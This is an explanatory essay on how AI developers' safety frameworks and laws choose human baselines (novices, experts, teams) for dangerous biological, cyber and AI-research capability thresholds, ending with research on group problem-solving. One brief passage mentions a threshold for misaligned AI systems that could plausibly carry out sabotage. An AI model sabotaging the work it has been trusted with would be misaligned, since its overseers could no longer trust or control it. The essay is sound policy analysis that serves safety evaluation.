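# Typical experts, top experts or teams: choosing the human baseline for dangerous AI capability thresholds

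## What is a human baseline, and why does a danger threshold need one?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which model capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers have since built on these policies in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that companies carry out the policies unevenly.

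Most frameworks contain an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a set level of a dangerous capability, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, the company could release a model only if its abilities were still well short of the threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capabilities that could open new ones. Models with High capabilities need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capabilities also need them during development. In practice, safeguards are filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of how people use the model, and security against theft of the model.

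To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run capability evaluations, which test the skills that matter for the danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to design one. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows the worry to insiders, people who already work at the power station or the waterworks. They can already program and know the site, so testing the AI system on those skills would be pointless. They can't move through a protected network, so the official tests whether the system can supply that skill. The official then decides that the system crosses the threshold if its attack code works 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on this number before the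 test, because arguing about it is much more damaging once the score is known.

A developer can set a danger threshold by asking what level of skill would make the risk of harm unacceptable, or by starting from a comparison, for instance with what attackers can already do. Comparison with people is attractive because raw scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored about 56% on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The percentage alone doesn't show whether that is alarming, but the result is much easier to judge once you know that 36 virologists averaged about 22%.

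That 22% is a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of specified people on the test that the model takes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its purpose of comparing AI with human abilities in general. A danger threshold usually needs specialists, because the average educated adult could offer little help with a failed virology experiment, and almost any model would look highly capable by comparison.

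It is hard to test people and models under equal conditions. On one biological design task that Anthropic used in 2026, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources. A model can do worse than people in such a comparison because its budget was too small. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) therefore asks developers to disclose important differences between the human test and the model's, to give the statistical uncertainty of the human score, and to justify summarizing human performance with any figure other than the average or the measure used for the model.

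A developer can set a threshold without a human baseline, but it then has to rely on someone's opinion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no human scores for three new tests of biological prediction. The company set provisional thresholds for them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the choice difficult for all three.

### How a score becomes a decision

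The biology section of the same system card illustrates the whole chain. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company hypothesizes that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things that stop novices, particularly in troubleshooting and the unwritten knowledge that people pick up at the bench. It therefore runs four tests of those skills, each with a bar taken from experts. On three of them, the bar is the 80th percentile of expert scores, roughly the score that four experts in five fail to beat. On the fourth, it is a consensus score, built from the experts' most common answer to each question.

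Astra easily beat the virology bar of 31%. On a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, it scored 48% against a bar of 36%, which came from 12 experts with PhDs. On a test of commonly published procedures, it scored 41%, below the bar of 54%. On the consensus test, where the bar is 80%, Astra answered 63% correctly but declined many questions because of its safety training. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it wants an upper limit on what the model could do, which raises the score to 90%. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four bars, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High and keep the corresponding safeguards.

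The system card gives no formula for getting from three out of four to High. The company describes the decision as precautionary and adds that laboratory studies with real people could still change it. The reasoning also has a gap, because the threshold is about what novices can do with help, while the tests measure whether the model knows more than experts do.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

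One way to compare a model with specialists is to give both the same test and see who scores higher. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the OpenAI model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Such comparisons are easy to repeat because the people need to take the test only once, and every later model can be compared with their scores.

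Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The human baseline in an uplift study is a control group of similar people who attempt the same task with, say, only a search engine. Such a study needs fresh participants and often weeks of their time, but it directly measures how much a model helps people, which is what matters for a threshold about novices.

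A threshold can be based on whether a model could replace a specialist whom a project would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains such a threshold, for models that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading weapons specialists. Besides answering questions, a specialist on a project chooses the approach, notices when a plan is hopeless and knows how far to trust their own advice. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold, largely because experts who worked with it found its strategic judgement, its ideas and the calibration of its advice inadequate. The *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that fewer than ten experts may have been involved.

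Replacement is the hardest of these to test, and companies fall back on opinion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had already maxed out most of the relevant tests. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

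How a model compares with experts does not determine how much it helps novices. Suppose novices solve 5% of a set of laboratory problems with a search engine and 12% with a model that would solve 40% by itself, more than most experts. The novices gain only seven percentage points, perhaps because they cannot describe what went wrong or do not recognise the good answer among the bad ones. Conversely, a model that solves 20% of the problems falls short of an average expert who solves 25%, but a novice who simply copied its answers would still go from 5% to 20%. So a threshold set at expert performance is not necessarily the cautious choice when the concern is misuse by novices.

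### Which people?

Within any of these comparisons someone still has to choose the people, and the candidates differ enormously.

A novice has a basic technical education but no training in the specialty. A typical expert is a qualified specialist near the middle of the field's range of performance. "Top expert" can mean one of the few best specialists in the field or the best scorer in a sample. The best scorer among 12 volunteer virologists, for example, may be far less skilled than the best virologist alive. OpenAI's 80th percentile falls between typical and top.

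A baseline can also come from a group. An interacting team works on the task together and gives one joint answer, which may be better or worse than its best member's answer would have been alone. A pooled score is the share of questions that at least one person or team in a set answered correctly, and it requires no cooperation. Adding another team can raise the pooled score but never lower it. The score may be higher than any actual team could reach, because a question counts as correct even if nobody knew which answer was right.

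An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A model scores 40% on a test of 100 questions. The average expert scores 25%, the best expert in the sample 38%, the best team 45%, and all the teams pooled 60%. The last column of the table also assumes, for illustration, that models improve by a steady ten points a year.

| Bar | Score | Has the model (40%) crossed it? | When models cross it |
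|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 25% | Yes, by 15 points | 18 months ago |
| Best expert in the sample | 38% | Yes, by 2 points | Between two and three months ago |
| Best team | 45% | No, 5 points short | In six months |
| All teams pooled | 60% | No, 20 points short | In two years |

Two developers could reach opposite decisions from this score while each follows its own framework exactly. A developer whose bar is the typical expert should have had its stronger safeguards running for a year and a half, while one that compares its model with the best team doesn't need to act yet. The lowest and highest bars are three and a half years apart.

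The comparisons in the two middle rows are also less certain than they look. A score of 40% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points from chance alone, so a slightly different set of questions could easily have put the model behind the best expert or level with the best team. Only the comparisons with the average expert and the pooled score are reasonably reliable.

Real tests produce the same split. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI gave two human baselines for the consensus test described above: 80% for the experts' consensus and 63% for the 80th-percentile expert with a PhD. Every model in the comparison scored between the two, so whether the models had overtaken the experts depended on which baseline was used.

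### Setting the bar too low or too high

If the threshold is too low, developers adopt burdensome safeguards before the danger exists. OpenAI writes that monitoring Astra for misbehaviour takes significant computing power, and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet its new security rules. Filters strict enough to stop an attacker will also block some biologists' ordinary questions. Gekker and colleagues worry that people who have seen a test raise false alarms may no longer believe it by the time the risk is real. A threshold that every new model passes also can't be used to tell those models apart. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests for roughly this reason.

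If the bar is too high, safeguards come after the danger has arrived. In the invented example, if the serious risk begins when a model matches the best single expert, at 38%, a developer that waits for the pooled score of 60% leaves the model without adequate safeguards for more than two years. A developer that acts at 25% maintains safeguards for about 16 months before they are needed. If the risk begins only at the level of the best team, acting at 25% is two years early and waiting for the pooled score is a year and a half late. Whether a bar is too high or too low depends on where the danger starts, which can't be determined from the test scores. That has to come from the threat model, which describes who might do harm and what is stopping them.

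A bar set too low is easier to correct than one set too high, because a developer can relax a filter that proved unnecessary but cannot recover a stolen model or reverse an attack. This is a reason to lean towards the lower bar when in doubt, though how far depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how bad the harm would be.

A developer can also keep its threshold unchanged and act before it is sure that the model has crossed it. OpenAI did this with Astra's hacking abilities. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level, and it tightened security while it continued testing. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

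## Which people do the current safety frameworks name?

Like the comparisons above, written thresholds refer to people whom a model may help, replace or have to match. Which of these three roles the people have matters as much as their level of skill. A model may need to supply only the one thing a team of experts lacks in order to help them, but it needs everything the team has in order to match them.

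The wording also changes often. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and two of them changed the human comparison for biological weapons.

### Anthropic's three comparisons

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, sets its lowest threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. Anthropic writes "individuals or groups", so the user may be a team of novices.

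The middle threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to take a new weapon all the way from design to use, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The team uses the model, which replaces the specialist. Anthropic's footnotes give only examples of what these terms might mean. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes, since the company has in mind teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble. The small number of specialists might be hundreds. "Otherwise" might mean a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.

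These footnotes strongly affect how capable a model must be to reach the threshold. The threshold is much easier to reach with hundreds of specialists than with ten, because the model has to replace only one of them, and the three-hundredth best person in a field is usually less skilled than the third. The recent PhDs also make it easier to reach, because a good team needs less help from the model. But the company doesn't specify how many PhDs there are or in which fields, and a team with the right subspecialty might not need an outside specialist at all.

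The 2023 footnote keeps the baseline fixed as models improve. Suppose each year's best model takes over another quarter of the specialist's work. A developer who compared each model only with the previous year's could conclude every time that little had changed, even though the 2026 model would have taken over three quarters of the work since 2023. The fixed date makes testing awkward, because a control group in 2026 would have to use three-year-old AI models, and scientists can't unlearn what they have learned from newer ones.

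The highest threshold covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates this ability only in AI research. Another threshold, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, has no human baseline. It depends on how much access and trust the systems have and on whether they could plausibly carry out sabotage.

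Since version 3.0, the consequences of crossing a threshold have been less automatic. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take itself separately from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry recommendations alone. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats early. It recommends that the industry do much more, with security strong enough that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would probably fail to steal the model. The exact position of the middle bar therefore matters more for the recommendation than for what Anthropic has committed to do.

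### How the middle threshold changed

The version history kept by Anthropic (2026) dates this threshold to version 2.1, in March 2025. The company has rewritten it twice since then.

| Version | Team that the model helps | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (from March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | None specified |
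| 3.0 to 3.2 (from February 2026) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (from May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Stand in for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.0 broadened the threshold in one way and narrowed it in two. Anthropic dropped the word "state", so a model could now cross the threshold by helping private groups. But Anthropic also added a very high minimum for the harm. A model that greatly sped up a government's work on a weapon that could kill thousands would have crossed the threshold in 2025 but not in March 2026, because the damage would fall far short of a pandemic's. The new text also covered only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the old one had included radiological and nuclear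 weapons. Version 3.1, which Anthropic published in April, left the threshold unchanged.

The May revision lowered the minimum harm and made the model's task harder. Suppose a model makes an expert-backed team twice as fast at every step but can't do the work of the missing specialist. If the weapon were harmful enough, the model would cross the threshold in version 3.0 but not in 3.3. If a model could replace the specialist, but the weapon were only about as harmful as COVID-19, it would cross the threshold in 3.3 but not in 3.0. So neither version is stricter in every case, and switching versions could change a developer's verdict on a model in either direction.

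Anthropic explains the revision in one line of its changelog, saying that the new threshold better tracks the threat that concerns it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a reasonable main scenario is one in which scarce expertise stops being a barrier, but worries about looking only at that path. Mowshowitz also expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants a much higher bar for changing the rules, especially when a decision is pending.

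The worry has some force, because the new wording affects how evidence counts. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The experts' complaints about its judgement, ideas and advice are good evidence that it can't replace a world-leading specialist, but much weaker evidence that it can't significantly help an expert-backed team, which has judgement of its own. Under the February wording, Anthropic would have needed a different argument, perhaps about the scale of the harm. The verdict changed little for most users, because the company released the public version of the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

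### From one junior researcher to a whole staff

The research threshold has changed more. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework had two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level one. It named large, top-tier teams, but its working definition didn't refer to people. A model met that definition if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

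Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is easier, since twice the input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. It also added a second way to cross the threshold that, unlike the first, compares models with people. Models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

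Version 3.4 made the acceleration route harder to meet. The new pace must now be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If AI does an enormous amount of research but progress only holds steady because other sources of progress are shrinking, Anthropic won't count the threshold as crossed. It argues that such a trend might well continue rather than accelerate.

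Other companies chose smaller human baselines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a High threshold for a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, mentions tasks representative of a single researcher's work.

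### Biology at the other companies

OpenAI's framework names novices and experts in its biology thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it can help novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, with known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. The framework defines "novice" but not "expert", so the word "expert" could cover a new PhD or the best person in the field.

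Helping an expert is the higher level, even though experts need less help, because the expert is attempting something that nobody has done. The novice's task is one that specialists already know how to do. Anthropic and Meta pair users with tasks in a similar way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that AI adds little for well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because they could already produce them. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this, because making such a project much easier matters even if the group could have managed alone. A threshold that pairs known weapons only with novices would miss that effect.

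Google DeepMind describes the people a model might help by their resources. Its September 2025 threshold applies to a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The February 2025 version named only a low-resourced actor, so the newer text covers more people. Resources don't measure skill, though. A brilliant biologist working alone in a garage and a group of untrained extremists both have few resources, but the biologist needs far less help from a model.

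Meta's framework describes users in the most detail. It begins with catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios, the ways a model might contribute to each. For known weapons of medium impact, the users are small cells of people with low or moderate skill. For weapons of high impact, they are well-resourced groups of highly skilled people, and for novel biological agents, a group with extensive resources. A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and the company can't control the risk.

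Meta gives examples of the abilities that a model would need in each scenario. For the low-skill cells, these include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant subspecialty and a talent for explaining science to non-experts. For the highly skilled groups, Meta again lists PhD-level knowledge, so the academic level expected of the model stays about the same even though the users are far more capable. This suggests that Meta has a typical expert in mind even for the worst weapons, whereas Anthropic now requires a substitute for a world-leading one. In Meta's scenario for novel agents, the group can "meaningfully accelerate" its work, which is close to the "significantly help" wording that Anthropic dropped in May. A model that sped up a well-funded group without replacing anyone could therefore trigger Meta's scenario without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

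The companies also make different assumptions about what users would have without the model. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the first widely used chatbots. Anthropic's 2023 footnote lets the comparison group use GPT-4. Meta considers only outcomes that people can't currently achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Help that GPT-4 could give would therefore count towards OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds but not towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The difference is small compared with what current models can do, and all three baselines prevent a developer from excusing a new model because last year's was nearly as dangerous.

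### In cybersecurity, people mostly disappear

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe targets and tasks, and name no people. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September 2026, and OpenAI didn't need to decide how skilled a hacker to compare it with. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold doesn't name anyone either. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

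The difference from biology makes sense because a model can't do lab work unless someone connects it to a robot, so the danger usually depends on the person doing the work. In cybersecurity, the model can often act by itself, and a developer can watch it break into a test network. Human comparisons are still useful for judging how hard the network was to break into.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, noted that the company then thought cyber operations required "significant investigation", but no later revision added one. Mowshowitz calls the omission odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Anthropic still tests for these abilities and restricts them. It reported that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and limited direct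 access to vetted users. But the policy contains no human comparison that outsiders could use to judge when such restrictions become necessary.

Meta instead names a team. In one of its scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in widely used programs much more cheaply or quickly than people could. "Human expert teams" would, on average, need at least a month to find these flaws. The model has to get the same result as the team more cheaply or quickly, but it doesn't have to find anything the team would miss.

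The framework gives no team size, so a month of a team's work could mean three person-months or ten. "On average" is also imprecise, because some teams will find a given flaw in a day and others never will. The evaluation avoids these problems because it doesn't require timing a human team. Meta first compares models with human experts on professional-level challenges. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple challenges within ten attempts each, the company provisionally rates it High and moves on to realistic tests. For the team-month scenario, working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular real-world program is one example of a result that would confirm the rating.

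Allowing ten attempts makes the first stage fairly easy to trigger. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would need to succeed on only about 13% of single attempts to reach 75%, because it would fail all ten about 25% of the time (0.87^10). A human expert with one attempt at each challenge could have a higher success rate per attempt and still score lower.

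### What "expert-level" means in law

California's SB 53 is the only text here that uses the phrase "expert-level". Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the ways it lists is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

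The statute uses "expert-level" to describe the model's assistance, which has to match what an expert would give. The expert is not the user or someone the model replaces on a project. The statute doesn't define "expert-level" or specify who receives the assistance, so a company could read it as the advice of an ordinary PhD or of a world-leading specialist, given to a novice or to a state laboratory. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. This exclusion resembles the companies' fixed baselines. In cybersecurity, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and doesn't mention experts.

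The vagueness matters less than it might, because SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and requires them to publish a framework describing how they define and assess those thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its scaling policy and addresses the statutory definition in a separate compliance framework, so a model below the policy's threshold isn't necessarily below the law's.

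The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code describes the weapons risk as the possibility that a model might significantly lower the barriers to entry for "malicious actors" or increase their potential impact. It describes cyber risk similarly, and neither description specifies a level of expertise. Companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, but they can choose which people to compare the model with, or make no human comparison.

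### Teams as users and teams as yardsticks

The table below puts the texts side by side. "Matched" means that the model has to do as well as the person or team.

| Framework or law | Domain | Person or team named | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Helped |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Helped |
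| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | One of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists | Replaced |
| Anthropic | AI research | The company's entire research staff | Replaced |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity | No threshold | None |
| OpenAI, High | Known biological and chemical threats | Novices | Helped |
| OpenAI, Critical | Novel biological threats | An expert | Helped |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Cybersecurity | Nobody | None |
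| OpenAI, High | AI research | A mid-career research engineer | Matched |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Helped |
| Google DeepMind | Cybersecurity | Nobody | None |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Any team at Google working to improve AI | Replaced |
| Meta | Known weapons of medium impact | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Helped |
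| Meta | Weapons of high impact | A well-resourced group of highly skilled people | Helped |
| Meta | Novel biological weapons | A group with extensive resources | Helped |
| Meta | Cybersecurity | Human expert teams working for a month or more | Matched, at lower cost or in less time |
| SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An unspecified expert | Matched |
| SB 53 | Cybersecurity | Nobody | None |
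| EU Code of Practice | Weapons and cybersecurity | Malicious actors | Helped |

Eight rows name a group of people. In five of them, all about chemical or biological weapons, the group is the model's user. Teams are the baseline only in AI research and in one of Meta's cyber scenarios. None of these texts requires a model to match a team of biologists before stronger safeguards apply.

To see how much the two readings differ, suppose a project needs six kinds of expertise and a team has five of them. One model is excellent at the sixth and mediocre at the rest. The team easily beats it on a broad test of all six, but can finish the project with its help. Another model is slightly better than the team at those five and useless at the sixth. It might beat the team on the broad test, but the team still couldn't finish the project with its help. A developer that waited for a model to beat the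 team's score would miss the first model and raise the alarm about the second.

A team's score can still be useful when the team is the user, if it serves as the control in an uplift study. For Anthropic's middle threshold, the natural study would compare a well-funded team of recent PhDs using the model with a similar team that had recruited the specialist. If the teams did equally well, the model would have replaced the specialist, regardless of how either team compared with the model working alone.

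## When do teams outperform individuals, and by how much?

Comparing a model with a team instead of the best single expert sets a higher bar only if teams do better than their best members. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for more than a century. They usually find that a group does better than its average member but not its best one.

A team shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member would alone, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member would. To measure either, researchers need to know how people would do alone. Some test the same people first alone and then together. Others compare the team with a nominal group, which is an equal number of similar people who work alone. The numbers have to be equal because the best of five people will usually outscore one person picked at random, even without working together.

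Process loss is what a team loses through poor coordination, conflict or reduced effort. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, give the fictitious example of a weight-pulling study in which individuals pull 100 kg on average and teams of four pull 105 kg. The team beats its average member, but four people pulling separately would pull 400 kg in total, so the team loses almost three quarters of its potential.

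### How members' abilities combine

A team's potential, meaning what it could achieve without any process loss, depends on the task. The psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed the standard classification of tasks in 1972. In an additive task, the members' efforts add up, as when people pull a load or list ideas, so doubling the team doubles its potential. In a disjunctive task, the team has to settle on one answer, as when it solves a puzzle, so its potential is that of its best member. In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed, as when climbers on one rope can move only as fast as the slowest. A larger party is more likely to include a very slow climber, so its potential tends to be lower.

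A team's chance of success can depend heavily on whether only one member has to succeed or all of them do. If five people each have a 90% chance of success, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999%, while the chance that all five do is 59%.

Real teams fall short of their potential in ways that also depend on the task. People pulling a rope fail to pull at the same moment, and some slack off when nobody can tell how hard they are trying. In brainstorming, only one person can talk at a time, and groups hardly ever produce as many ideas as the same number of people working separately. A common failure with puzzles is that one member has the right answer but the team picks another.

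Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which the psychologist Paul Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, who had the lowest status of the three. Crews failed to choose the correct solution about one time in ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, but one time in three when the gunner had. Nate Meikle, who studies teams at the University of Kansas, suggests a motive that would fit this result. In an interview with Niccum (2022) in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, he says that people want the right answer but may want to please the boss more.

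### The Lorge–Solomon formula

Even a team that gains nothing from discussion should solve more problems than a typical individual, simply because it has more people who might know the answer. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out how many more. If each person solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others, then all n people fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them solves it is therefore

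P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Lorge and Solomon applied this to an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that groups are better at solving problems. Marjorie Shaw had given 21 students working alone and five groups of four the same three puzzles, such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. The individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 attempts (8%) and the groups in 8 of 15 (53%). Shaw thought the groups did better because their members interacted.

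On one puzzle, 14% of individuals succeeded, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups of four would include someone who could solve it. Three of the five groups (60%) solved it, a gap that chance could explain. The same was true of a second puzzle. On the third, no individual succeeded but three groups did, which the formula can't explain. Five groups, two of which solved everything and two of which solved nothing, are too few to measure how much discussion helped, but the results do show that a large lead over individuals can come mostly from having more people.

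The formula also shows how much a team's score depends on recognising correct solutions. Suppose five people each solve 20% of problems, independently of one another. If the team recognises any correct solution a member finds, it solves 67% of the problems. If it adopts a solution only when at least three members have found it, it solves about 6%, less than a third of what each member would solve alone.

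Now suppose that half of the problems are beyond everyone, and that each member solves 40% of the rest. Each person still solves 20% overall, but a team of five solves only 46%, even if it recognises every correct solution. Adding people also helps less, because a team of any size can solve at most 50% of the problems, whereas twenty people whose successes were independent would solve 99%.

| What the members can solve | Team's score if one correct solution is enough | Team's score if three members must find it |
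|---|---|---|
| 20% of all problems, independently | 67% | 6% |
| None of one half and 40% of the other half, independently | 46% | 16% |
| Exactly the same 20% of problems | 20% | 20% |

In every row, the average member scores 20%. Similar abilities hurt a team that can recognise a correct answer, because the members duplicate each other's successes. But similar abilities help a team that relies on agreement, because people who can solve the same problems are more likely to agree on the right answer. So the members' average alone isn't enough to predict a team's score, and a diverse team is better only if its members can tell when one of them is right.

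Experts in the same field probably resemble the middle row more than the top row. They have read the same papers and learned the same methods, so a problem that one of them can't solve is more likely to stump the others too. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, a mathematical study of team problem-solving, similarly finds that a team of agents with limited ability may fail, however large it is, if they aren't creative enough.

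The formula leaves out how members affect each other. In thesis experiments, Hoppe found that it greatly overpredicted how well pairs would do on a complex logic problem. Pairs did no better than individuals, although groups of three did. Hoppe concluded that the two people in a pair had interfered with each other.

### Recognising a right answer

People are good at recognising some kinds of correct answer and surprisingly bad at recognising others. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, gave 296 people online one of two types of puzzle. In one, they had to find a closed loop that visited every point in a network exactly once. Such a loop is hard to find but easy to check by tracing it. In the other, they had to find a winning move in a game played on a network, which is hard to check because you have to think through every possible reply by the opponent. Roughly 18%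 of people solved the hard version of each puzzle.

Everyone then saw a correct solution, a wrong one and their own, and had to accept or reject each. Among people who had failed to find a loop, 88% accepted the correct one and 94% rejected the wrong one. Among people who had failed to find the winning move, 36% accepted the correct move and 45% rejected the wrong one, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

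Amir and colleagues fed these rates into a simulation of groups that needed a majority to accept the correct solution and reject the wrong one. Performance on the loop puzzle kept improving as groups grew, but performance on the game peaked at 12 members and then fell. A group of 12 almost certainly includes someone who has found the right move, so a thirteenth member mostly adds another vote that will probably be wrong.

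Groups keep improving as they get larger only if the average member judges a proposed solution correctly more than half the time. If 20% of members can solve the problem and always judge solutions correctly, the other 80% need to be right more than 37.5% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5).

The participants in this experiment didn't talk to each other. In a real team, whoever had found the winning move could have explained it and might have persuaded some of the doubters, though Torrance's gunners didn't always persuade their teammates.

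### When groups beat their best members

The best-known examples of strong synergy come from code-breaking puzzles. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) compared individuals with groups of two to five. In these problems, ten letters stand for ten numbers in an unknown order. On each turn, players choose a sum written in letters, such as A + B, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what one letter stands for and find out whether they are right. The aim is to crack the code in as few turns as possible.

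*Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a problem-solving study of 760 students. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals, and chose more complex sums. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and pairs tended to do no better than the best of two people working alone.

This task suits groups unusually well because everyone has the same information and can follow the others' reasoning, and the game corrects wrong guesses at once. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

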